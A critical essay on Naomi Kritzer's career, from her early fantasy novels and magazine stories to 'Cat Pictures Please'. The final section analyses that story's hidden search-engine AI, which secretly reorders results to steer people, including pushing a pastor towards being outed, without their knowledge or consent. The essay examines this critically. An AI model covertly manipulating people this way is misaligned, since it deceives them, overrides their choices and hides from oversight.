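# Naomi Kritzer: Her Career as a Writer and the Making of CatNet

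## First stories and five fantasy novels, 1999 to 2006

Naomi Kritzer (born 1973) is an American writer of science fiction and fantasy who lives in St. Paul, Minnesota. She is best known for "Cat Pictures Please", a 2015 short story told by an AI that wants to help people and look at pictures of their cats, and for the young adult novels that grew out of it. Her prizes include four Hugo Awards, a Nebula and a Lodestar, according to the notes to a podcast interview, *Sample samsa with Naomi Kritzer on Episode 269 of Eating the Fantastic* (Edelman, 2025).

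### Magazines, lengths and prizes

Science fiction and fantasy still have a working market for short stories, which most other popular fiction lost decades ago. When Kritzer started out, that market consisted of print magazines: *Asimov's Science Fiction*, *Analog*, *Realms of Fantasy* and *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* (*F&SF*). Writers mailed typescripts to editors and waited for a reply. Kritzer usually tried *F&SF* first, partly because she liked it and partly because its editor, Gordon Van Gelder, rejected stories quickly.

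Online magazines were still new in 2002, when one of them, *Strange Horizons*, bought a story from Kritzer. Jed Hartman, an editor there, had asked her for one at a convention. Kritzer told Kourbeti, who interviewed her for the magazine's podcast in 2025, that print had more readers at the time and that an online sale left the author with no copy to put on a shelf. But people could read the story without a subscription and email it to their friends. Online magazines have since become much more important relative to print. SFWA's *Naomi Kritzer* (2016), a profile from the professional association of science fiction and fantasy writers, lists sales to *Asimov's*, *Analog* and *F&SF* alongside the online magazines *Clarkesworld* and *Lightspeed*.

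The field's awards sort fiction by word count. A short story runs to fewer than 7,500 words, a novelette (a word hardly anyone uses outside the field) from 7,500 to 17,500, and a novella from 17,500 to 40,000. Anything longer is a novel. Six awards matter for Kritzer's career:

| Award | Who decides | What it honours |
|---|---|---|
| Hugo | Members of the annual World Science Fiction Convention (Worldcon), by vote | Science fiction and fantasy, with a category for each length |
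| Lodestar | The same voters | A young adult book; the convention presents it with the Hugos, though formally it is not one |
| Nebula | Members of SFWA, by vote | Science fiction and fantasy, with a category for each length |
| Locus | Readers of the trade magazine *Locus*, by poll | Science fiction, fantasy and horror, including first novels |
| Edgar | The Mystery Writers of America | Crime and mystery writing, with a young adult category |
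| Crawford | The International Association for the Fantastic in the Arts | A writer whose first fantasy book came out the year before |

Anyone who buys a Worldcon membership can vote for the Hugo Awards, while the Nebula is closer to a judgement by colleagues. *SH@25 Episode 12*, the Strange Horizons podcast page for Kritzer's interview, encouraged listeners to buy a membership for the 2025 Worldcon in Seattle and vote.

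### Apprenticeship

Kritzer grew up in Madison, Wisconsin. She studied religion and South Asian studies at Carleton College in Minnesota, according to the college's *Naomi Kritzer '95 earns 2025 Hugo Award for Best Novelette* (2025). After graduating in 1995, she worked as a technical writer, according to her publisher's biography, Penguin Random House's *Naomi Kritzer*. Her religion degree is clearly relevant to her first novel.

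Kritzer had been sending stories to magazines since high school. The oldest rejection letter she could find while preparing *My 2025 WisCon Guest of Honor Speech* (2026) dates from 1989, when she was sixteen. In the speech, she recalls the one creative writing class she took in college, where a student asked the professor which of them had what it took. The professor answered that what it took was not giving up, and that he couldn't know who would do that. Kritzer remembers thinking that she could. In 1997 she joined the Wyrdsmiths, a writers' group in the Twin Cities (Minneapolis and St. Paul) that she still belongs to, and the rejections began to arrive much faster.

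She made her first sales in 1999, about ten years after that early letter, a wait she considers fairly short. SF Encyclopedia's *Kritzer, Naomi* lists "Faust's SASE", in the September 1999 issue of *Scavenger's Newsletter*, as her first published story. (An SASE is a self-addressed stamped envelope, which writers enclosed with a typescript so the editor could mail a reply.) Her first professional sale was "Gift of the Winter King", a fantasy story that *Realms of Fantasy* published in 2000.

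"Gift of the Winter King" taught Kritzer a lesson about choosing a protagonist that she still uses. As a teenager she had followed a formula from the fantasy writer Marion Zimmer Bradley's anthology introductions, in which Joe has his butt in a bear trap and the story is how he gets it out. The draft she gave the Wyrdsmiths had a protagonist whose convictions stay the same from the start of the story until death. The criticism was harsh, and one member began by assuring her that he really liked her as a person. As she listened to him, she realized that she had picked the wrong protagonist. A secondary character did change, so Kritzer rewrote the story with that woman as the narrator.

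Kritzer amended Bradley's formula so that the story is about how Joe "has changed by his struggles to get it out", and whether he gets free is secondary. This small change affects a writer's choice of protagonist. The natural choice in Bradley's version is the character with the biggest problem, but in Kritzer's it is the character whom events change, who may be a bystander.

Kritzer learned a second lesson from an afterword by the novelist Orson Scott Card. He explained that the monster in one of his stories *was* the character's guilt, so the word "guilt" never appeared in it. Kritzer began asking what her own drafts were about, then revising them so that readers could find the theme if they looked, without anyone having to state it.

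Both lessons shaped "St. Ailbe's Hall", which *Strange Horizons* ran in two parts in 2004. The story concerns dogs that people have enhanced to human intelligence and keep as unpaid labour. One of the dogs wants baptism, and a priest has to decide whether to baptise it. An early, shorter version from the late 1990s was nearly Kritzer's first professional sale, but editors told her that nothing happened in the opening pages. She cut it and sent it out again, but still could not sell it. A couple of years later she started over, keeping the premise and the Siberian husky, and this time put the priest's change of mind at the centre. *Analog*, *Asimov's* and *F&SF* all declined the new version too. *Strange Horizons* took it, although the magazine would not normally have accepted a story of that length.

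### Eliana's Song

Kritzer sold her first novel in 2001 to Bantam, a large New York publisher. She had written it as a single book, but Bantam published it as two, *Fires of the Faithful* in October 2002 and *Turning the Storm* in 2003, which together make up Eliana's Song.

The story is set in an invented country with Italian-sounding names and some features of the Renaissance. Sixteen-year-old Eliana studies violin at a conservatory that shelters its students from war and an unexplained famine. Power belongs to the Circle, a body of mages, and the Fedeli, a religious order whose inquisitors hunt down what remains of an older faith, the Old Way. Eliana gets a new roommate, Mira, who is evidently lying about her past. A catchy song about a murderous stepmother also reaches the conservatory, and it may have a forbidden meaning. The Fedeli kill one of Eliana's classmates for heresy, and the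 Circle kidnaps another. Eliana learns the real cause of the famine, leaves the conservatory, crosses the ruined countryside and ends up leading a rebellion.

In the second book, the protagonist leads an army called the Lupi, which includes freed slaves, but the mages are burning her soldiers to ash. So she resigns her command, disguises herself as a boy and uses stolen orders to join a musical ensemble inside the Imperial enclave as a spy, according to the plot summary on *Naomi Kritzer's Novels*, a page of the author's website.

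Fantasy Literature's *Fires of the Faithful by Naomi Kritzer*, a later review, points out that the dominant religion in the books resembles Wicca, with a Lady and a Lord and approval of magic, while the outlawed Old Way derives from Christianity, though its God the Father figure is female. A good deal of fantasy about persecuted believers reverses these roles. Eliana herself is not devout. She grew up with the Lady and joins the Old Way for political reasons, because she cannot tolerate what the Fedeli and the Circle do. The reviewer thinks this keeps the focus on how power corrupts a religion rather than on which religion is right, which seems a fair reading of the plot. The same review finds some of the dialogue too modern.

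Reviewers at the time liked the first book. *Publishers Weekly*, an American trade magazine whose advance reviews help booksellers and librarians decide what to order, reviewed *Fires of the Faithful* on 2 September 2002, a month before the paperback came out. The reviewer compared the novel to chocolate cake, calling it an "instant addiction", and admired how quickly readers could get into the half-familiar setting. The reviewer also took the plot threads, which were loose because the book was half of a longer novel, as a hint that sequels were coming.

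*Fires of the Faithful* also reached the Crawford Award shortlist, according to Locus' 2020 interview *Naomi Kritzer*. The field for that award is narrow because only writers whose first fantasy book appeared in the preceding calendar year are eligible, according to Fantastic Fiction's *Crawford Award*. Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 2003* lists the novel eighth in the Locus readers' poll for best first novel, in a strong year when Richard Morgan's *Altered Carbon* came third. This was a good, though not sensational, start for a first novel published as a $6.99 paperback.

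### Dead Rivers

Bantam then bought a trilogy from Kritzer based on a proposal, before she had written the books. *Freedom's Gate* came out in 2004, *Freedom's Apprentice* in 2005 and *Freedom's Sisters* in 2006.

The Dead Rivers books take place on the steppes and deserts of an alternative Central Asia ruled by Greeks. Kritzer had first used this world in a short story, "Spirit Stone". The Greeks keep control through soldiers and the Sisterhood of Weavers, sorceresses who command captive djinni. Most of the conquered people, the Danibeki, are slaves. Some have escaped to the steppe, where they live as nomads called the Alashi. The Greeks consider them bandits.

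Lauria, the heroine, is twenty, freeborn and half Danibeki. Her work for Kyros, a Greek officer, includes catching runaway slaves. Kyros sends her to spy on the Alashi disguised as a runaway. To make the disguise convincing, he first places her in another officer's harem, where both men swear that no one will touch her, but they break their word. She leaves on schedule, traumatised and furious, with Tamar, a fourteen-year-old concubine who has caught her sneaking out and threatens to raise the alarm unless she can come too.

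In a later review, the blog Pixelated Geek found *Freedom's Gate* most interesting once Lauria and Tamar reach the Alashi. The tribe has a test for newcomers, which depends less on fighting than on whether former slaves can stop behaving like slaves. "It falls to us to teach you to be people," the Alashi tell them. Lauria and Tamar repeatedly fail because they immediately obey any order without asking what it is for or whether something else needs doing first. Lauria, who has never been a slave, does as badly as Tamar, and she realizes how much of her life she has spent earning the approval of her country's conquerors.

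Lauria changes sides, but the Alashi find out what she used to be and cast her out. In the second book she starts freeing the people she once dragged back, and she apprentices herself to a sorceress to get one of them out of a mine. In the third the Weavers have imprisoned her, and Tamar is working to divide them from within. SF Encyclopedia describes the trilogy as expanding on material similar to Eliana's Song. In both, a capable young woman discovers what the power that raised her is doing and turns against it, though Lauria has more to answer for than Eliana. The trilogy also follows Kritzer's rule about change more closely, since its whole plot depends on the heroine giving up the beliefs she starts with.

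The reviews were mixed. The *Publishers Weekly* review of *Freedom's Gate*, reproduced on Apple Books, called the first volume competent and full of action but found its plot conventional and less inventive than that of *Fires of the Faithful*. A year later, the magazine's review of *Freedom's Apprentice* was much warmer. It found more depth and suspense in the second volume than in most sword-and-sorcery, and credited the rescues, in which Lauria and Tamar have to free captives' minds before they can try to free their bodies. Kritzer later returned, in a very different kind of story, to the problem of a rescuer who arrives unannounced to help someone who may not yet want to leave.

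### The loss of a publisher

The trilogy sold poorly. Kritzer has told the story several times without giving sales figures, and in each account the economy then collapsed and she was left without a publisher. She told Kourbeti that the last volume, *Freedom's Sisters*, came out as the economy was cratering, but in her WisCon speech she placed the crash right after it. The speech fits the dates better, since the book appeared in 2006, the American recession began in December 2007, and the worst of the financial crisis came in the autumn of 2008. The crash can therefore hardly explain the trilogy's poor sales, though it may well help explain why no publisher would take a chance on what she wrote next.

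Bantam did not want any more of her books. She fired her agent to try a different one but could not find another, and most large publishers will not read a manuscript submitted without an agent. She wrote three more books: an urban fantasy about a Minneapolis woman who unexpectedly inherits the Ark of the Covenant, and two children's novels, a science-fictional shipwreck story and a fantasy about a passage into another world. None of them sold. By her own account, she could not sell a book for about a decade, and for part of that time she was so discouraged that she had trouble sending out short stories as well. She eventually returned through the magazines.

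Kritzer attributes much of this to luck. She told Kourbeti that publishing runs on superstition. When her first novel came out with a green cover, people were appalled, because everyone in the business believed that green books did not sell. The cover of *Freedom's Apprentice* showed a woman with a bare back, in the style of the covers of Jacqueline Carey's erotic fantasies, which were selling very well. But the scene it depicted takes place in Central Asia in January, and the book contains no sex. Kritzer asked her editor whether she should add some, and the editor said no, the cover was just marketing. Kritzer doubts that the cover caused the trilogy to fail, but she complains that when a book fails, publishers find it easier to blame the author than to reconsider the packaging.

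She adds that careers like hers are common but that writers avoid discussing them. Those who are doing well prefer to think that a vanished colleague made a mistake or took a break by choice, "because if it's luck, your luck can change". Kritzer also has a reason to favour luck as an explanation, since her own books failed. The lukewarm review of *Freedom's Gate* leaves open a less flattering one, that the trilogy may have opened with its weakest volume. The second book got a better review, but this did not save the trilogy, and readers who skip the first volume seldom start with the second.

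The case for luck is fairly strong when it comes to timing. Kritzer told Locus that her earliest novels would probably be published as young adult fiction if she sold them now, but that in the early 2000s there was far less fantasy in that category and publishers gave it less attention. *Fires of the Faithful* has a sixteen-year-old heroine, a school and a rebellion, all of which were common in young adult bestsellers within a decade. Some teenagers did read it at the time. At the 2019 Worldcon in Dublin, a woman asked Kritzer to sign a creased, water-stained copy and told her that the two Eliana books had got her through her teenage years.

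Most people never noticed Kritzer's five fantasy novels, and she regularly meets readers who think *Catfishing on CatNet* (2019) was her first novel. Even Kourbeti, who had gone back through the early stories to prepare for the interview, remarked on how long Kritzer had taken to move from short fiction to novels, and had to be told about the earlier five.

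## Return through magazine fiction, and the later prizes

### A friend as agent

By about 2010 Kritzer was still writing short stories but hardly trying to sell them. She would send a new story to one magazine and stop submitting it when it was rejected. This almost guaranteed failure, because several editors often reject a good story before one accepts it. "St. Ailbe's Hall" sold only after several rejections, so it would have gone unpublished if she had given up after the first.

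Lyda Morehouse, Kritzer's best friend and a fellow writer she had met through the Wyrdsmiths, put an end to this. Morehouse told her to hand over the files and offered, as Kritzer recalled to Kourbeti, to send them out and "pretend I am your agent". Magazines don't require an agent for short fiction, so Kritzer could have submitted the stories herself, but the rejections presumably hurt Morehouse less because the stories weren't hers. Morehouse did some of the persisting that Kritzer's college professor had said was necessary.

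One of the stories Kritzer had put away was about a girl living on a seastead, a privately run platform at sea. She had wanted to write a young adult novel about the girl, but after three unsold books she couldn't face another, so she wrote short stories instead. She sent the first to *Asimov's*, which turned it down, saying it read a little like chapter one of a novel. Kritzer completely agreed and shelved it. Morehouse then sent it to *F&SF*, where Gordon Van Gelder bought it, said there might be more stories about the character, and asked to see those too.

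"Liberty's Daughter" appeared in *F&SF* in the spring of 2012. Five more Seastead stories followed, the last in the summer of 2015, according to the story list on Kritzer's website. She had in effect sold the magazine a serialized novel, which she calls "a little bit old school". Readers left comments under the list asking when they could buy the book. Fairwood Press, a small publisher, published the stories as the novel *Liberty's Daughter* in November 2023.

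*Publishers Weekly* gave the novel a starred review and praised its worldbuilding. On release day, Kritzer quoted that review on her blog, along with one by the novelist Cory Doctorow. He wrote that science fiction is full of competent men running their families with a firm hand, but has very little about how much "being raised by a Heinlein dad would suuuck". Robert Heinlein was the American writer who did most to make the self-reliant competent man a stock hero of the genre. The book was a finalist for both of the field's young adult awards, the Lodestar and the Andre Norton Award, SFWA's prize for younger readers' fiction, about fourteen years after Kritzer had been too discouraged to write it.

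### The magazines and the prizes

Kritzer lists sixteen new stories between 2011 and 2015, but most of her recognition came later. The table below excludes her AI fiction, and its results are from the Science Fiction Awards Database.

| Story | Where and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Liberty's Daughter" | *F&SF*, May/June 2012 | 20th among novelettes in the Locus poll |
| "The Wall" | *Asimov's*, April/May 2013 | Joint first among short stories in the magazine's readers' poll |
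| "So Much Cooking" | *Clarkesworld*, November 2015 | No prize; a year's-best anthology reprinted it |
| "The Thing About Ghost Stories" | *Uncanny*, November/December 2018 | Hugo finalist |
| "Monster" | *Clarkesworld*, January 2020 | Hugo finalist |
| "Little Free Library" | Tor.com, April 2020 | Locus Award for short story; Hugo finalist |
| "The Dragon Project" | *Clarkesworld*, March 2022 | WSFA Small Press Award |
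| "The Year Without Sunshine" | *Uncanny*, November/December 2023 | Hugo and Nebula for novelette |
| "The Four Sisters Overlooking the Sea" | *Asimov's*, September/October 2024 | Hugo for novelette; first in the magazine's readers' poll |

Three of her four Hugos date from 2024 and 2025, one of them for an AI story. *Clarkesworld*, *Uncanny* and Tor.com (now called *Reactor*) all publish online, where anyone can read a story for free. Free access probably matters for a prize that thousands of convention members vote on. Even the exception in the table, "The Four Sisters Overlooking the Sea", went online once it was up for awards, though it first came out in *Asimov's*, which sells its issues.

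Much of Kritzer's fiction takes place in a world readers recognize, with one major thing changed, according to *The Year Without Sunshine* on the blog SFF Remembrance. In "So Much Cooking" the change is a pandemic of H5N1 bird flu, and the story consists entirely of posts on a food blog. Natalie, who writes the blog from Minneapolis, opens with a friend's recipe for roast chicken. In the first lines she insists that she runs a food blog and not a disease blog, admits that the rumours make her nervous, and explains that she deals with anxiety by cooking. She has also resolved to post four healthy recipes for every dessert.

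Natalie then takes in two nieces, whose mother is a nurse and could infect them, and later two more children, as Bitter Tea and Mystery's *Short Story Wednesday* (2021) recounts. She has more people to feed as supplies shrink. Stanford Rewired's *"So Much Cooking" — and Digital Reading* notes that pandemic stories tend to follow doctors or the scientists looking for a cure. This one instead follows Natalie as she tries to feed her household.

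The blog format lets Kritzer leave the heroism implicit, in line with her rule about unstated themes. One reader commented on her website that they realized how many people Natalie had saved only on a second reading, because she never takes credit. The reviewer in Flogging Babel's *Short Fiction Review* (2020) dislikes fiction disguised as another kind of writing, is not keen on domesticity, and complained that only one character has any depth, but still found the story moving.

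That review appeared in March 2020, when the story had suddenly become topical. A few weeks earlier, Kritzer had used it to write her own shopping list. She said in her WisCon speech that she never needed the egg replacer or the dried milk, but she never ran out of toilet paper. In April she published an essay about what she had got wrong. Natalie never mentions flattening the curve. reallylol's *Didn't I Write This Story Already?* (2020) quotes a passage in which Kritzer wrote that if 34% of patients die with treatment, many more will die once the hospitals run out of beds.

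"Little Free Library" came out that same April. A Little Free Library is a box on a post where passers-by can take or leave a book. In the story's opening, Meigan builds hers from a kit and decorates it with stones from Lake Superior. One borrower takes books and leaves small artworks in exchange, including drawings and figurines. One item is a leaf, which a reader's review on LibraryThing describes as almost, but not quite, a maple leaf. Meigan and the borrower become friends through the objects left in the box, without meeting.

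"The Four Sisters Overlooking the Sea" is a much angrier story. Morgan, a scientist, studied communication in gray seals until she lost all her data and, with it, her career. Fifteen years later, according to the synopsis on Kris Yotam's wiki, she and her husband Stuart move to a small Cape Cod town devoted to the legend of the selkie. In the usual version, a seal sheds her skin to become a woman, and a man who hides the skin can keep her as his wife.

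Finn (2025), who read the story on the day of the Hugo results, called it a tale of betrayal and revenge and found the betrayal outrageous but believable. The Frumious Consortium's *Hugo Awards 2025* (2025) ranked it first among the nominated novelettes but thought the category was weak. Of these stories, this one differs most clearly from the kind of fiction Kritzer says she prefers.

### The case for brighter futures

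Kritzer told Kourbeti that she finds people working together more interesting than people trying to destroy each other. She also said she knows nothing about military manoeuvres, so any she thinks is clever probably isn't. "The Year Without Sunshine" has a more specific origin in the "lifeboat" exercise, which a teacher in an American school in the 1980s might set on a free Friday afternoon. Forty people have got into a fallout shelter with space and supplies for twenty, and the class has to decide which twenty must leave. Kritzer's class once did the exercise in Spanish for the vocabulary.

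Kritzer remembered these exercises only as a sign of how odd the decade was, until her friend Elsa Sjunneson, a writer with disabilities, described taking part in one. The other students all assumed that anyone disabled would be among the twenty eliminated, while Sjunneson sat among them. Other disabled friends told Kritzer that disaster stories also treat disabled people as excess weight.

So Kritzer wrote a story, published in *Uncanny Magazine*, in which a neighbourhood keeps a disabled woman alive. She wanted the community to be the character that changes, which extends her old rule about Joe and the bear trap from one person to a few city blocks. She also ruled out the familiar twist in which the person in the wheelchair turns out to be a neurosurgeon and saves the hero. The woman, Susan, is a retired theatre costumer with severe lung disease who teaches crochet.

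Ash has darkened the sky, and the electricity in Minneapolis fails for two to four hours a day. Susan's oxygen concentrator draws 500 watts. Her husband Clifford runs it from a generator during the cuts, but his propane is nearly gone. The narrator, Alexis, collects enough from neighbours for about two more weeks. Someone then suggests generating power with bicycles. One person pedalling makes about 100 watts, so five would be enough in theory, but the neighbours build for twelve because people are unreliable. A wind turbine takes over when there is wind, and batteries even out the supply. When both the grid and the wind fail, a car alarm calls teenagers from the surrounding blocks to pedal.

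Months later, raiders from the suburbs come for the neighbourhood's food. They expect a slow response, but the neighbours have been running to alarms since spring. The neighbours catch two boys and show them the bicycles, and one boy asks whether Susan is a doctor or an engineer, since he can't see why else she would be so important. His question repeats the lifeboat exercise, and a teenager named Hakeem refuses to play it, answering, "Susan is a member of our community."

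Kritzer mostly avoids the neurosurgeon, though Susan does turn out to be useful. She minds children nobody else has time for, and her house becomes a winter shelter because its old-fashioned furnace works without electricity. The drills that keep her breathing also prepare the neighbours to defeat the raid. They therefore benefit from saving her, but they hand over their propane before anyone knows about the furnace or the raid. The benefit comes from their habit of turning out to help someone, which they would have acquired whoever Susan was.

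The more serious objection is that Kritzer makes the problem easier for her characters. The lifeboat exercise fixes the supplies in advance, so saving one person always means losing another. Kritzer drops that condition. Her neighbours can make more power by pedalling, water still runs, the pharmacy still gets insulin, and Alexis concedes that with no grid they could not have kept Susan alive. The story is a fair criticism of the exercise, because real shortages often leave room for more work or better organization, but it doesn't address cases where there really are only twenty places.

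A review in *Locus*, quoted on Kris Yotam's wiki, raised a related doubt. It called the story hopeful and well researched but asked whether less amiable people with "an awful lot of arms and ammo" would inevitably confront such a place. Kritzer does send attackers, but they are incompetent. One trips and breaks his ankle, and the gun in his holster is an air pistol. The neighbourhood is also less gentle than a summary makes it sound, and its kindness takes some force to protect. Parked cars block the streets at its border. Several residents own guns and argue for shooting looters, and two of them bring weapons to the raid, though neither draws. The copper wire for the generators comes from suburbanites who took it off dead looters.

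Kritzer relies on Rebecca Solnit's *A Paradise Built in Hell*, a history of disasters in which people mostly cooperated, as evidence that people would behave this well. A story cannot show this, because its author decides what the characters do. Kritzer also likes Doctorow's argument that if you arrive at a neighbour's door with a gun, she will meet you with one, but if you bring a covered dish, she can put her gun away and you can have a potluck.

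Her second reason is that a depressing number of people miss the point of cautionary tales, though she accepts that such tales have a place. Her example is a well-known internet joke in which a technology company proudly announces the Torment Nexus, from the novel *Please Don't Build the Torment Nexus*. The joke is thin evidence, and "So Much Cooking" counts somewhat against her claim, since Kritzer herself heeded that grim story's warning and stocked up in time.

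Her point about memory is more persuasive. As a child of the 1980s, she read many novels about nuclear war, and most have blurred together. She still remembers David Brin's *The Postman*, more than twenty years after last opening it, because its survivors start to rebuild by restoring the mail.

Kritzer had to apply the idea to her own city in 2020, while revising *Chaos on CatNet*, her second CatNet novel, set in a future Minneapolis. That May a police officer murdered George Floyd, and the fires that followed destroyed a bookstore her characters visit. Kritzer missed her deadline and didn't know what future to describe. Morehouse advised her to write the Minneapolis she wanted to see. In the novel, she rebuilt the store with solar panels on its roof and added unarmed safety officers, who give her heroine vouchers for a warmer coat. When she gave the WisCon speech in 2025, the real store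 had reopened at another address, but the state of the real police depressed her. She argues that change is hard to demand and that it helps to have a picture of where you are going, though she doesn't claim that the novel changed anything.

Some of this confidence comes from local politics, which she has covered since 2004 in election guides that thousands of people now read, some in the voting booth. According to WisCon's biography, she is probably better known in the Twin Cities for these guides than for her fiction. The guides are blunt. In the one for the *Primary Election 2026*, she dismisses several candidates with the words "Don't vote for."

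### *Obstetrix*

Kritzer's newest book, *Obstetrix*, is closer to a warning. In 2022 the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that had protected a right to abortion, and states were free to ban it. Kritzer told Legerski (2026), in *Book Stuff*, that she began to wonder what a state would do if its laws drove out all the obstetricians, and one answer was that somebody might kidnap one. Tordotcom published the resulting novella on 9 June 2026.

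Liz, an obstetrician in North Dakota, has performed what may be the state's last abortion, on a woman with failing kidneys. A jury acquits her, but the publicity leaves her unable to find work. She interviews with a supposed group of midwives that is really one midwife from a fundamentalist cult, and wakes up a prisoner in the cult's compound. The men carry guns, and the women have no say even in naming their babies. Liz hates her captivity but discovers how much she has missed delivering babies. Some of her patients are teenagers, and a fourteen-year-old girl who wants to be her apprentice is about to be married off. Liz comforts herself and the girl with stories, some from memory, and with a book hidden in a toilet tank. Kritzer told Legerski that one theme of her work is that words matter.

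Reviewers mostly enjoyed it as a thriller but disagreed about whether it should have been more than that. Mogsy (2026) gave it four stars out of five in *Novella Review*. Mogsy had expected more topical commentary but was content with a short survival story that keeps the politics in the background. Skiffy and Fanty's *Book Review* found it tense and heartfelt, but too close to the present to count as science fiction.

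Mahvesh Murad, in *Reactor*'s *Save the Girls* (2026), found the book very readable but, unlike Mogsy, objected that Kritzer had developed neither the cult nor the society around it. She also thought the way Liz escapes works against the book's feminist themes. *Publishers Weekly*, in an extract on BookBrowse's *Book Summary and Reviews of Obstetrix by Naomi Kritzer*, found the premise chillingly plausible but the climax lackluster. Since two reviewers separately criticized the ending, it is probably a real weakness. Doctorow called the book "a perfect thriller", but he did so in an endorsement, and most endorsements are enthusiastic.

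Kritzer had worried instead that reality would overtake her. *Obstetrix* mentions the FBI, and in 2025 she told Kourbeti that she wasn't sure the agency would still exist when the book came out. In December 2026 she discussed the body horror of pregnancy and the appeal of cults on Write On! Radio (2026), in *Obstetrix w/ Naomi Kritzer*, although Murad had found no body horror in the novella.

The main 2026 awards honoured work from 2025, and her website lists no new short fiction for that year, so she seems to have had nothing eligible. *Obstetrix* is eligible for the 2027 awards. "The Year Without Sunshine" has won another prize, for best international novelette, according to *Uncanny Magazine*'s *Fishing Fortress Science Fiction Award Winner*.

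Kritzer has also finished a second novella, a fantasy about two teenage girls whose mother works as a psychic at a Renaissance festival. In 2025 she expected to have news about it soon, but in her posts from the following summer, such as *OBSTETRIX is out! & some upcoming events*, she promotes only *Obstetrix*. She does mention that at a Minneapolis convention in July she would read something she had written that March.

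## "Cat Pictures Please": an AI that tries to help

"Cat Pictures Please," the story that made Kritzer's name, came out in January 2015 in the hundredth issue of *Clarkesworld*, while the Seastead stories were still running in *F&SF*. It began with the joke that the internet loves cat pictures. Kritzer wondered what would follow if the internet were conscious and this were literally true. The odd corners of the web she stumbled into while putting off work also helped inspire the story, according to MPR News' *St. Paul author takes home the highest award in sci-fi* (2016).

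SF Encyclopedia describes "Cat Pictures Please" as a tale of a "well-meaning emergent AI". An emergent AI is a mind that arises unplanned from software built for another purpose, in this case a search engine. This one is well-meaning in that it wants people to do well, though its help may not work and people may not have asked for it.

### The debt to "Maneki Neko"

Kritzer's narrator says its favourite story is "Maneki Neko" (1998) by the American writer Bruce Sterling, which *Lightspeed* has reprinted. A maneki neko is a ceramic cat with one paw raised to beckon good fortune. Sterling's hero, Tsuyoshi Shimizu, restores old videotapes in Tokyo and runs small errands for a computer network. When he buys an iced coffee, his handheld computer tells him to get a second one. He gives it to a dishevelled businessman on a bench outside, who is amazed to receive his favourite kind. In return, strangers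 on the network send Tsuyoshi and his pregnant wife pickles and baby clothes. He met his wife because the network urged him to approach a woman in a video store and talk about Felix the Cat.

The narrator of "Cat Pictures Please" enjoys Sterling's story because its characters all obey the AI, and admits that this is wish fulfilment. The narrator counts roughly five stories about evil AIs for every one about a trustworthy AI.

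Its summary of Sterling leaves out half the plot, though. Louise Hashimoto, an American prosecutor, has arrested a man who ran part of the network, and the network has tormented her ever since. Her letters go missing, car alarms sound as she walks past, and thousands of emailed cat pictures have made her computer useless. When she comes to Tokyo, Tsuyoshi's machine has him buy a bottle of aftershave and give it to a tourist, whose own machine has him pour it into a hotel air vent. Louise's bodyguard is violently allergic to it. Tsuyoshi doesn't know what the errand is for, and the tourist doesn't seem to either.

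Tsuyoshi at least knows the network exists. It speaks to him directly, and he can refuse its requests, as he does when it sends him to a ladies' room by mistake. Louise never agreed to any of it. Kritzer's narrator calls Sterling's AI benevolent without mentioning Louise, so readers who know "Maneki Neko" have an early reason to be wary of the narrator's idea of benevolence. Kritzer may or may not have intended this, but the omission suits a character who is very sure of its own good will.

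### A mind inside a search engine

A team of programmers at a large corporation in Mountain View, California, created the unnamed narrator, and none of them knows that it is conscious. Google is based in Mountain View, and the story's first sentence, "I don't want to be evil", plays on Google's old motto, "Don't be evil".

The AI in "Cat Pictures Please" knew as soon as it woke up that it wanted cat pictures. It didn't know what it was for, and it settled on being helpful. In the opening pages, which StoryBundle previews from *Cat Pictures Please and Other Stories*, it tells readers that it knows where they live, work and shop, what they eat, and what arouses and disgusts them. It adds that it probably knows the colour of their underwear and may know exactly where they are from their phones.

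The AI then moves directly from describing what you do to telling you what you should do. It says you should buy a house two neighbourhoods over, within your budget and a short walk from the coffee shop you like, where the local school is better. It also says you should eat less cheese, because you are probably lactose intolerant, and see a dentist. The advice is sensible, and anyone might welcome some of it. But the AI has inferred all of it from records of past behaviour, which can show that you like the coffee shop but not whether you want to move.

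The narrator explains its ambition by describing what a search engine does. It says that finding what people type, or working out what they meant to type, takes no consciousness, but adds, "You need a consciousness to give them what they actually need." Working out what someone meant still serves that person's own request. When the AI gives people what it thinks they need, it acts on its own judgement, and they may disagree or never have thought about the matter.

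The AI looks for guidance in existing moral codes. It finds the Ten Commandments mostly inapplicable, since it doesn't covet anyone's cat and only wants a picture of it. It also consults the Eightfold Path, the Buddhist programme of right speech, right livelihood and six other practices. It then turns to the Laws of Robotics, which the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov devised for the robots in his stories. A robot must not harm a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that rule, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two rules. Kevin Spicer recounts in *The AI Computer as Therapist*, a peer-reviewed article, that the narrator finds these codes of limited use because they were written for beings with bodies.

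Asimov's clause about inaction is particularly awkward for a search engine. A robot in a room can prevent only the accidents it sees, but an AI that watches millions of people make bad decisions would never finish preventing harm unless someone told it which harms count.

Still, the narrator dismisses the older codes rather quickly. The commandment against false witness and the Buddhist practice of right speech don't require a body, and both apply directly to a mind that acts by choosing what people read.

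Kritzer told MPR News that because the AI has no body, all it can do is "try to manipulate people". It can move some search results above others, so that a person comes across a suggestion and thinks they found it by chance. David Steffen, in *Hugo Short Story Review*, calls these changes undetectable.

Kritzer's AI manipulates people not only because it has no body but also because it is in hiding. Sterling's network has no body either, but it calls people and tells them what it wants. Kritzer's AI could also introduce itself and ask for what it wants if it chose to stop hiding. It does come out of hiding to some extent by telling its story.

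### Stacy, Bob and Bethany

The AI tries to help three people, and each case raises separate questions about its intention, the result and the person's consent. Its intention is good in all three cases. None of the three people consents, because that would require knowing roughly who was helping and how, and nobody knows the AI exists. The lack of consent matters much more in some cases than in others.

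Stacy is a young woman with a job she hates and a roommate who never washes the dishes. The AI picks her partly because she posts excellent cat pictures. It concludes that she has untreated depression and tries to steer her towards a therapist and a better job. She eventually gets both, and loves the job.

Things turn out about as well as they could for Stacy, and her lack of consent does little harm. The AI shows her more of some things than she would otherwise see, but she could have found them herself, and she decides what to do about them. If she learned the truth, she might well be grateful, but she might equally be appalled that a search engine had diagnosed her from her browsing. The AI can't find out which, because she doesn't know it intervened. It also draws a dubious lesson from her success, that people will change if someone pushes them in the right direction.

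Bob is the pastor of an extremely conservative church. He preaches against "sodomite marriage" but watches a lot of gay pornography and reads Craigslist ads from men seeking casual sex with men. (Spicer finds him a little predictable.) The AI has read the research and concludes that gay men stay gay and that those who are out are much happier. So it decides that someone should out Bob, and steers him towards men on Craigslist who might know who he is.

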